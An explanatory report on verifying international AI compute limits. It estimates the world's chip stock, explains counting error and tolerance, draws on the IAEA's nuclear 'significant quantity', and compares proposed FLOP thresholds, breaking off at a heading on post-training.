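# How Much AI Compute Can Go Unaccounted For Under an International Agreement

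## What it means for AI compute to go unaccounted

Unaccounted compute is AI hardware that is neither listed in a verified declaration nor located at a monitored site. Many proposed international agreements on AI would limit how much computation a developer may use to train a model. Inspectors would check such a limit by locating the world's AI chips and determining how their owners use them. But no inventory of millions of objects is exact, so an agreement's designers have to decide how large a discrepancy its parties can accept.

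Suppose two rival states sign such an agreement and each declares its chips. One declares the equivalent of 1.9 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-center chip, while production and import records point to 2 million. The other 100,000 may be in a warehouse or an undeclared data center, they may have been scrapped, or the records may count one shipment twice. The other government needs to know whether the gap matters. It can't tell from the percentage alone, because 5 percent of a large stock can be enough hardware to do what the agreement forbids.

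### Chips, operations and H100-equivalents

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor designed mainly for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's chips supply over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps public statistics on AI hardware. Google and Amazon account for much of the rest. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the 2025 price of Nvidia's H100 or the closely related H200 at $22,000 to $30,000, and that of a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, at $33,000 to $42,000.

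A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and the size of a training run is measured in total FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. An H100 peaks at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so in a day at full speed it performs about 1.7 × 10²⁰ of them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 would need 64 years for that even at its peak speed, which real training runs never sustain, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. The distinction matters for an agreement because a limit in FLOP caps the total amount of work, while inspectors count machines, and fewer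 machines can do the same work by running longer.

Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100 and multiply by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 counts for about 2.3 H100-equivalents and Amazon's Trainium2 for about two thirds of one. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules on China, counts for only about 0.15. The number of chips on a warehouse's list of serial numbers can therefore be quite different from its total in H100-equivalents. The unit is also based on specifications, not performance in use. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that newer chips can improve at running models by much more than they improve in FLOP/s.

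Inference, which means running a finished model to produce output, draws on the same supply of chips as training. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it split its compute that year roughly equally between inference and research and development, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A model can also be trained further before it is used, for instance to make it reason better. This post-training usually takes far less compute than the first training. An owner can move a chip between any of these jobs, so a chip that inspectors have never seen could be doing any of them.

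### Why agreements count chips

The drafters of these agreements worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Once it exists, the training that the agreement was meant to prevent is over, and the result is a file that people can copy. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they choose a low limit.

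So compute is an imperfect stand-in. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even if inspectors proved a developer had trained a model with fewer than a given number of operations, it would take a separate analysis to show that the number was the right one. Better algorithms add to the problem because they let the same chips produce a more capable model every year. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well as hardware.

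Chips can be counted, and they leave a trail of factories and invoices that has no equivalent for algorithms or datasets. Frontier training takes thousands of chips, few other uses would explain such a purchase, and the supply chain is extremely narrow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins processor to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines. Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025.

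The argument is strongest for new chips and for very large numbers of them. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' task into guarding chips in monitored facilities, tracking new production, and finding existing chips that stay hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first if violations come to need far less compute, and guarding and tracking to remain workable even then. Baker and colleagues similarly distinguish checking declared uses from ruling out undeclared ones. Unaccounted compute falls in the second category, so a chip that its owner misuses during monitoring is a problem for the agreement but is still accounted for.

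### The size of the world's stock

Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Its best estimate of the total, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

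Other published figures are consistent with this total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI for a figure of 20.2 million chips, by which they almost certainly mean H100-equivalents. They assign 1.12 million of these to China, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies about 1.2 million H100-equivalents for the chips that China bought legally or made itself. In the same study, 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up roughly 3 percent of the global stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million, or anywhere from 19 to 26 million given the rounding. Twenty million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 is therefore a reasonable baseline for calculating shares. One percent of it is 200,000 H100-equivalents, and 0.1 percent is 20,000.

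The baseline goes out of date quickly. The stock tripled during 2025, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. Josh You found in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped a tenth of the 2025 baseline in a single quarter of 2026. In May, Epoch AI expected the stock to roughly triple again in 2026, which would bring it to some 60 million by the end of the year. That figure is an extrapolation, though, while the baseline of 20 million comes from a methodical count.

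It is possible to know how many chips exist without knowing where they are. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the compute shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, so even full disclosure between the two governments would leave out nearly a fifth of the world's capacity. Of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents in Koopmanschap and Barten's account, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a company but had matched only 15 percent of the total to identified facilities. That share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for very large sites and used only public sources. A treaty inspectorate would start from declarations and use public evidence to test them.

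### The dangerous quantity, the tolerance and the counting error

Discussions of unaccounted compute tend to run together three numbers that come from different places.

The dangerous quantity is the smallest unaccounted amount of compute that would let someone do what the agreement prohibits. Nuclear inspectors call their version a significant quantity. Determining the dangerous quantity is a technical question, though the answer is uncertain, and it depends entirely on what the agreement prohibits. The 100,000 H100-equivalents missing in the example would need under six hours at peak speed, or about a day at a quarter of peak, to perform as many operations as DeepSeek-R1's training required. If the agreement prohibits runs of that size, a 5 percent gap is very large. If it prohibits only runs a thousand times larger, the same chips would need almost eight months at peak speed, or more than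 two years at a quarter of it, and the other side might have time to find them.

The tolerance is the amount of unaccounted compute that the parties agree not to treat as a possible violation. They negotiate it, since neither the physics of chips nor the economics of training determines it. They may set it well below the dangerous quantity to leave a margin, or above that quantity because inspectors cannot account for compute more precisely.

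The counting error is how far an honest inventory can be from the truth. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed shipments that amount to 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025, but the model of You and colleagues gave 2.54 million. At well over two H100-equivalents per chip, the difference is about a million H100-equivalents, or ten times the gap in the example, even though nobody was hiding anything. In January 2026 the same group revised its assumptions about which TPU models Google had been buying, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by about 5 percent and their estimated computing capacity by 36 percent.

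Inspectors with access to Nvidia's and Broadcom's order books could quickly clear up both of those discrepancies, but others would remain. For Huawei's output of Ascend chips in 2025, You and colleagues found a figure of 200,000 from the US Commerce Department and one of about 800,000 from SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm. They suspect that the official figure covers only chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain. If so, the figures differ fourfold mostly because the two sources counted different things, and two governments could easily make the same mistake in their declarations. Chips in transit also cause discrepancies. The 4 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counts as sold but not running are absent from data centers, but not because anyone is hiding them. The headline figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also leave out unsold inventory, and its total for China leaves out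 smuggled chips.

A real inspectorate should therefore do far better than a factor of two. No one has yet tried to take such an inventory with full access, so how much better is unknown. The inventory would need to be very accurate, because an error of 1 percent of the world stock is 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice the amount that could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in an afternoon.

An agreement can work by counting only if the counting error is smaller than the tolerance and the tolerance is smaller than the dangerous quantity. If the error is larger than the tolerance, inspectors will keep accusing honest states. If the tolerance is larger than the dangerous quantity, a violator can accumulate that much compute without breaking the rules. When the counting error is larger than the dangerous quantity, no tolerance meets both conditions, and the parties need another source of assurance,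 such as informants or inspections of suspicious sites.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the training of AI models, so no official tolerance is in force. The numbers under discussion come from researchers and advocacy groups. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight detailed proposals, only some of which include a compute threshold.

Scher and colleagues drafted a full agreement around a coalition led by the United States and China, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from their more ambitious AI proposals for fear of falling behind the other country. They also think this could change quickly after a serious incident, as attitudes to arms control did after the Cuban missile crisis. Negotiators would then use whatever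 figures had already been proposed. The most specific figure in Scher and colleagues' draft is a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 at 2025 prices, that anyone may keep together outside a monitored facility. This limit applies to each location and does not by itself cap the total across all such locations.

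## How nuclear inspectors set a significant quantity

The idea of a dangerous quantity comes from nuclear inspection, which has used fixed numbers for about half a century. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian uranium and plutonium into bombs. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors visit its reactors and fuel plants to check the declaration. Their measurements are never exact, so they need to know how large a discrepancy must be before it could hide enough material for a bomb.

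The standard inspection agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the goal of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", where diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use. The agreement doesn't define "timely" or "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) describes how an advisory group of technical experts set out to define them. In 1977 the group proposed figures for how much missing material matters, how soon inspectors should notice, how likely they should be to notice, and how often they could accept a false alarm. The group called these figures provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

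### Definition and values

The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". Inspectors therefore have to show only that they can't rule out a state building a bomb from the missing material, not that the state could build one.

The table gives the amount for each material and its conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn it into bomb parts. The last column gives the IAEA's goal for how soon inspectors should detect a diversion, as Cochran quotes it from an earlier edition of the glossary.

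| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Separated uranium-233 | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks in other forms | 1 month |
| Any of these in irradiated fuel | Same amounts | 1–3 months | 3 months |
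| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Bomb-makers want uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. The IAEA calls uranium highly enriched once that share reaches 20 percent. It treats highly enriched uranium, plutonium and uranium-233 as materials that can go into a weapon without further enrichment or time in a reactor. Thorium and uranium below 20 percent need one of these steps first.

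These are round figures for broad categories, and they fit some materials poorly. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2012) puts the critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, at about 400 kg for 20 percent enriched uranium and 28 kg for 90 percent, with the same neutron reflector around both. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in either case, which means 125 kg of uranium at 20 percent and about 28 kg at 90 percent. It is therefore less than a third of a critical mass at 20 percent and almost exactly one critical mass at 90 percent. Cochran also finds a mismatch at the 20 percent line. If a state took one significant quantity of uranium enriched to that level, counted as low-enriched, and enriched it further, it would have about three significant quantities of highly enriched uranium.

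The IAEA has another unit, the "effective kilogram", that adjusts for quality. For enriched uranium, inspectors multiply the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 20 percent counts as 4 effective kilograms. H100-equivalents adjust for chip quality in a similar way.

### From one bomb to eight kilograms

The numbers are meant for a state's first nuclear weapon. *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (Cochran and Paine, 1995), a report for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, notes that the IAEA cites a 1967 United Nations document as its source for the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values. Cochran explained that the plutonium figure starts from the 5 to 6 kg that government officials had usually given, since the bombing of Nagasaki, as the minimum for a simple first-generation bomb. The Nagasaki bomb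 itself reportedly contained 6.1 kg. According to Cochran, the IAEA then added an allowance for material lost in manufacture, such as scrap from casting and machining. This brings the total to 8 kg, roughly a quarter of which is the allowance.

The allowance makes the standard looser, because a state has to divert 8 kg of plutonium before the IAEA counts the loss as a possible bomb, even if only 6 kg would end up inside it. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed to build a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary.

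The significant quantity determines how thoroughly inspectors must check a facility. They should be able to conclude that nobody has diverted that much or more between one yearly balance of the accounts and the next. The IAEA therefore uses a single figure both as its estimate of the dangerous quantity and as the target for its inspections. Negotiators of an AI agreement might prefer to set the two separately. A state that diverted slightly less than a significant quantity, such as 7 kg of plutonium, could still be caught. Bruno Pellaud, then head of the IAEA's safeguards department, wrote to Cochran and Paine in 1994 that inspectors have some chance of detecting a diversion of any size.

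### The deadline

Eight kilograms of plutonium in spent fuel is a less urgent problem than 8 kg of plutonium metal, because a state would first have to extract it from highly radioactive waste. The IAEA accounts for this difference with conversion time, which it estimates by assuming the state has prepared everything else: it has the necessary workshops, its technicians have rehearsed with substitute materials, and its engineers have built and tested the non-nuclear parts. The estimate excludes the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

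Cochran checked the estimate for metal against the Manhattan Project. By his reckoning, Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less, so 7 to 10 days is reasonable for a well-prepared state today.

The IAEA stated in the 2001 edition of its glossary that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The goals of one month, three months and one year follow from that rule and govern how often inspectors visit. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports typical intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. The IAEA may use longer intervals where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities.

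For plutonium metal, the one-month inspection goal is longer than the estimated time needed to make weapon parts. A state that needs ten days could finish almost three weeks before a monthly inspection. Cochran also argues that a month is far too short for a response, because IAEA staff would have to write a report, the agency's board would have to take the case to the UN Security Council, and governments would then have to apply enough pressure to stop the program. He adds that limited budgets and resistance from member states keep actual inspections less frequent than the goals require.

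A violator may also take the material slowly. The IAEA distinguishes an abrupt diversion, in which a whole significant quantity goes missing at once, from a protracted one, in which small amounts add up over the year. Frequent visits help inspectors detect abrupt diversion, and the yearly material balance should reveal protracted diversion. Heinonen (2017), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, writes that the agency in practice gives more weight to the quantity goal than to the timeliness goal when it evaluates a year's inspections.

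### The argument that eight kilograms is too much

Cochran and Paine accept that inspectors need a significant quantity but argue that the IAEA's values are about eight times too high. They estimate that a state with low technical skill could produce a 1-kiloton explosion, equal to a thousand tons of TNT, with 3 kg of plutonium, and a highly skilled one with 1 kg. Their estimates for highly enriched uranium are 8 kg and 2.5 kg, respectively. They calculate that even the Nagasaki design would have yielded about 1 kiloton with half its plutonium. American weapon designers got a similar yield from 1 to 2 kg in a 1951 test.

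The amount of plutonium needed depends partly on the bomb's yield. For 20 kilotons, the yield at Nagasaki, the same estimates are 6 kg at low skill and 3 kg at high skill. The IAEA's 8 kg is therefore reasonable for a low-skill builder who wants that yield and allows for some waste, but too high for a capable state that would accept one kiloton. Paine said a one-kiloton explosion could still cause severe blast damage across some forty city blocks.

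Cochran and Paine think inspectors should plan for a technically capable state, because the rules apply to every country without nuclear weapons, including advanced industrial ones like Japan and Germany, and much of the knowledge needed for weapon design had been public for decades. They also object to the allowance for material lost in manufacturing, because a state can recover much of the scrap. They want the limit for each location set well below the amount one bomb requires, because a state can take material from several locations at once. They proposed limits of 1 kg for plutonium and uranium-233 and 3 kg for highly enriched uranium.

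The IAEA's own assumptions give this argument some support. The agency bases its deadline on a violator who has rehearsed every step and built every part of the weapon except the core, but it bases its quantity on one who can't design a weapon much better than those of 1945. A state that had prepared so thoroughly would probably have worked on using less plutonium too.

With a lower significant quantity, the IAEA could have to intervene much sooner. Cochran and Paine describe a fuel plant that handles 700 kg of plutonium a year, of which about 15 kg stays behind in the pipes and machines. The operators can measure that residue only to within about 10 percent, so each year adds about 1.5 kg of uncertainty. With a significant quantity of 8 kg, the uncertainty nears that amount after about five years. With a significant quantity of 1 kg, it would exceed that amount within the first year, and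 the IAEA would have to ask the operators to shut the plant and clean it out.

The choice of value also affects how governments interpret intelligence. At the time, the CIA estimated that North Korea had separated 8 to 9 kg of plutonium, enough for one or two bombs by the usual rule. With the better designs Cochran and Paine describe, it could have been enough for five or more.

The IAEA kept its values. In his 1994 reply, Pellaud wrote that the agency had reviewed them repeatedly, weighing the mass of material, its isotopic composition, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of inspections, and had each time found too little reason for a change. David Kyd, an IAEA spokesman, told the Wall Street Journal in an article that Cochran and Paine reprint that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. He said the member states set the values and preferred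 higher ones, partly because of the cost. The agency was spending $68 million a year on inspections, and Kyd thought that could easily double. Moore writes that halving the plutonium value to 4 kg today would require the agency, which is chronically short of money, to inspect about twice as often.

Weapons experts disagreed about how far to lower the plutonium value. The physicist Richard Garwin wanted 4 kg or somewhat less. Carson Mark, who had led weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, opposed any reduction because it wasn't clear that terrorists could build a bomb with less material. That objection is weak here because IAEA inspections are directed at states. The argument from the cost of inspections is much stronger, but it doesn't change the technical estimate of how much plutonium a bomb needs. The 8 kg figure is thus partly a budget decision, even though the IAEA defines it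 in technical terms.

### Plutonium and chips compared

Baker finds enough in common between nuclear and AI verification to draw lessons. In both cases, inspectors deal with equipment that has legitimate uses and is held by companies as well as governments, at sites full of secrets. They can also start from an account of a scarce item and check it. Baker is cautiously optimistic that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying rules on large-scale training would be no worse than ones nuclear inspectors have managed. However, he is concerned with verification in general, and the two cases differ most in how to choose the number.

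Physics sets a lower limit on the material a bomb needs. The critical mass is fixed for a given metal, density and surroundings. Skilled designers can use less material, as the dispute over 8 kg shows, but only within limits. Baker reports that after half a century of progress in weapon design, critics consider the IAEA's estimates too high by a factor of roughly two to eight. Dangerous AI has no known minimum amount of compute, and Baker noted in 2023 that any compute threshold would need updating as algorithms improve. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that his proposals, which borrow heavily from the nuclear system, would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train across many sites.

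A bomb also uses up its plutonium, so a state that diverts 8 kg gets one Nagasaki-type weapon and must divert more to build another. Chips, however, can start another training run the same day they finish one. At a quarter of their peak speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would need a little over nine days to perform the number of operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, so they could do it nearly forty times a year.

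Because chips can be reused, a state with fewer of them can make up the difference by running them longer. At a quarter of peak speed, 1,000 H100s could repeat DeepSeek-R1's training in about three months, while 100,000 could do it in about a day. Either number could be the significant quantity, depending on how long the chips would stay hidden. A state with too little plutonium can't make up the difference by waiting, and the deadline for detecting the material depends mainly on its form. The nuclear experts could therefore estimate an amount first and then ask how quickly inspectors had to find it. AI experts have to settle the detection time before they can calculate a number of chips.

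Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. The IAEA distinguishes material in item form, such as individually identifiable fuel assemblies, from material in bulk form, such as liquids and powders. Much of the accounting difficulty in Cochran and Paine's fuel plant arises because bulk plutonium sticks to the equipment and operators have to estimate how much. Chips are always items, so an honest owner doesn't lose 2 percent of them as residue, and a careful count can in principle be exact. Baker points out that the IAEA already tracks fuel assemblies by serial number, and that American and Soviet inspectors did the same with missiles. Belfield proposes unique identifiers and an international registry for advanced chips. He also notes that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, where each export-controlled good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

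Counting items has its own weaknesses. The IAEA lists dummy fuel assemblies and material borrowed from another plant during an inspection among the known ways to conceal a diversion. A data center could similarly use empty casings or chips from elsewhere, so inspectors would have to test a sample and visit related sites at the same time. There are also millions of chips to count. Baker roughly estimated the direct costs of inspection for rules limited to large-scale AI development in data centers. They were lower than, or roughly similar to, the costs that states accept for nuclear inspections, on which the IAEA spent about $150 million in 2022. The world's stock of chips has grown enormously since his estimate.

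Accurate counting helps only with chips that someone has declared. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq had come close to a nuclear weapon by using secret facilities while the IAEA concentrated on the declared ones. A stricter significant quantity for the declared plants wouldn't have exposed the secret ones. In response, states negotiated wider rights of access, but Baker finds that the IAEA still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to locate hidden sites. Once inspectors reach a suspected enrichment plant, they can wipe surfaces and look for telltale uranium particles, but Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI.

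The largest difference between nuclear and AI agreements is in what they prohibit. The effects of a nuclear explosion are well known, so the IAEA's experts could start with a bomb and work out how much material it needs. Nobody can similarly work out what training run would produce a dangerous AI capability, and Belfield notes that developers sometimes discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Negotiators of an AI agreement must therefore choose an activity to prohibit before anyone can calculate a significant quantity, and with much less evidence than the nuclear experts had.

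### What an agreement on AI could borrow

The IAEA's nuclear values don't apply directly to chips, but its practice of publishing a set quantity is useful because it lets both sides settle in advance what a discrepancy means. With a published quantity for chips, the two states in the earlier example would know before any dispute whether 100,000 missing H100-equivalents called for a check of the shipping records or an urgent inspection.

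With a published deadline, inspectors would know how often to count chips. The IAEA's assumption that a violator is well prepared also applies easily to AI compute. Inspectors would assume that the violator already had the data, code, electricity and staff, and would measure time from when the chips went missing.

The experiments and failed runs that come before a successful model are a rough counterpart to the allowance for manufacturing losses. OpenAI used more of its research compute in 2024 on experiments than on final training runs, so for a developer starting from scratch the allowance could be larger than the run itself. But a violator who copied a published method could skip most of the experiments, so Cochran and Paine's objection would apply more strongly here, and a cautious agreement would leave the allowance out.

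The reasoning behind the number should also be public. Cochran and Paine could challenge the 8 kg figure in detail because the IAEA had published that it covered a first weapon made by a state that lacked the most advanced techniques and would lose some material in the process. An AI agreement would have to state the size of the prohibited run, how fast hidden chips would work, how long inspectors need to find them, and how efficient the algorithms are. When one of these changed, the parties could recalculate the number without reopening the whole agreement.

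The IAEA's experience suggests that a figure for chips might not be revised once it is set. The agency's glossary has no legal status, and the standard inspection agreement leaves "significant quantities" undefined, so the agency could have lowered the values without a new treaty. But the supposedly provisional figures for uranium have stayed the same since at least 1980, when the first edition of the glossary appeared, and proposals to lower the value for plutonium have met the same objections about cost for three decades. For plutonium, the resulting error is at least fairly stable. A figure for chips that was right when the agreement was signed would become more permissive with every improvement in algorithms, so failing to revise it would do more damage.

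## Which prohibited activity should set the number

Negotiators of an AI agreement might want to prevent several activities, and a hidden stock of chips that is much too small for one may be plenty for another. A violator could use the chips to train a frontier model from scratch, train an existing model further, run thousands of copies of a capable model, or train a specialized model for something like pathogen design. A state could also leave the chips switched off and wait for the agreement to collapse.

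These activities need very different amounts of compute. They also differ in how good the evidence is that any particular amount is dangerous.

### Training a new frontier model

Most proposals start with a limit on the largest training run. Koopmanschap and Barten found compute limits in four of the eight proposals they compared, and the highest threshold for a ban is a thousand times the lowest. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) outlines a "pause button" for AI training, for which Koopmanschap and Barten record a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) both set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP.

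| Proposal | Training ban above | Approval, license or report above | Ban on speeds above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The figures are not fully comparable. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe 10²⁵ FLOP as a threshold that regulatory proposals often cite for closer scrutiny rather than a ban. Aguirre counts more operations than the others do. The definitions on the Keep the Future Human website include data preparation, fine-tuning, and the computation of any other AI model that produced some of the input. A developer could therefore reach Aguirre's limit with a final training run well below 10²⁷ FLOP.

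Still, a factor of a thousand is too large for accounting rules to explain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) estimated that renting the chips for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $7 million. At that rate, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $700 million, and a run at Scher and colleagues' limit about a million dollars. A violator on a fixed schedule would need a thousand times as many hidden chips to reach the highest limit as to reach the lowest.

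*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* gives the reasoning behind the lowest figure. It is a companion to the draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work. MIRI's staff want the world to have the most advanced AI it can have without a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe. The paper also explains why scaling laws, the usual forecasting tool, can't show how much compute would be too much. Scaling laws are curves fitted to small training runs, and developers use them to predict how accurately a larger model will guess the next piece of a text. But that accuracy doesn't show whether a model could run a research program. Someone would have to link it to a benchmark and then show that the benchmark reflects real work, which is notoriously difficult. The curves also assume fixed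 algorithms and data, and both are improving quickly.

MIRI therefore argues for caution. Its staff thought that existing models might already be close to some dangerous capabilities, and AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. MIRI also expected that any agreement would take one or two years to come into effect, and that better algorithms would make a run of 10²⁴ FLOP more productive by then. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement still had the same limits in May 2026.

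MIRI's staff call their choice of thresholds a gamble. The draft agreement would restrict research on new algorithms, so they are betting that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the algorithms and data that exist when the agreement begins. Nobody would check which methods a developer used below 10²² FLOP, so they are also betting that 10²² FLOP is too little even with illegally developed methods. Between those limits, inspectors would allow only techniques from an approved list. The owner of a hidden cluster could evade these rules and combine a large run with forbidden algorithms, and MIRI acknowledges that large covert clusters would remain a problem.

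The evidence for a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is mostly that nothing terrible has happened at that scale. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs around the time of the draft used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 500 times the limit, and MIRI agrees that the resulting models were not yet dangerous in the sense it worries about. So 10²⁴ is an amount that looked safe by a wide margin with the algorithms of 2025, rather than an estimate of where the danger begins, and the margin allows for what forecasters can't predict.

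Those who prefer a higher limit can point to the same record. If developers have already trained much larger models without catastrophe, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP gives up a lot of useful AI, and MIRI concedes that this would be a serious drawback of setting the limit too low. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP because it was above any training run known in early 2025, so his limit would have stopped further growth without outlawing existing practice. Heim and Koessler, who wrote about domestic regulation, argue that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds, and a ban is the strictest requirement. In 2024 they described a threshold between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP as very cautious even for a rule that only triggered oversight. A higher limit is also easier to enforce because, as MIRI notes, 100,000 chips working on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips working on one of 10²⁴.

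Much of the disagreement comes from what each author expects the limit to do. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence and would use liability law and licensing to manage less extreme systems. He says that a compute limit probably wouldn't prevent human-level AI powerful enough to disrupt society unless it were quite low. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone builds AI that could automate AI research, so they need a limit that low. An agreement with their aim can't use Aguirre's cap, even though both documents are about preventing superintelligence.

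### Compute as a stand-in for capability

All of these limits are based on the assumption that more compute means more danger. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that compute is a poor proxy for risk and that fixed thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but accept much of the criticism, calling training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which in turn correlates with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, and some abilities appear to arrive suddenly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

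Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's critique overlooks the limited function of compute, which only has to serve as an initial filter. A regulator uses it to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, then tests those models to decide what precautions their developers must take. Compute suits this job because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it without seeing the code or data. It is also hard to game, because with a given algorithm, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model. Direct tests of capability are a better measure of danger but come too late to serve as the filter. The European Union's AI Act mostly fits their description, since a company whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission but can try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

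This is a good defense of the European rule, but it covers only part of what an international ban requires. Inspectors can't run follow-up tests on a model that nobody admits to having trained. For hidden chips, they have to rely on the compute estimate alone, which Heim and Koessler advise against except for a few precautionary measures that regulators could later lift.

A ban needs a different justification. MIRI's staff rely on compute because a model can be tested only after the training they want to prevent. They also argue that compute would track capability more closely under their agreement than it does today, because the agreement would hold back the advances in algorithms and, to some extent, data that now weaken the link. That is plausible for declared developers who obey the research rules, but much less so for a violator with a secret cluster, who has no reason to obey them.

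Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger because they can miss dangers nobody has thought of, but would use them to recalibrate the compute limit. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than earlier models had needed, an expert panel could lower the limit. Legal writers have similar worries about fixed limits. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) starts from the need for laws to identify which models pose the greatest dangers, and the law firm Cravath (2026) warns that more efficient training may make definitions based on FLOP unsustainable.

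None of these critics offers another quantity that inspectors could measure before a secret training run. Because the proxy is weak, there is reason to treat any compute limit as uncertain by at least a factor of ten and to state whether the limit should err toward being too low or too high. The proxy is also weaker for some uses of compute than for others, since the scaling laws describe the initial training of general models and little else.

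### Post-training an existing model

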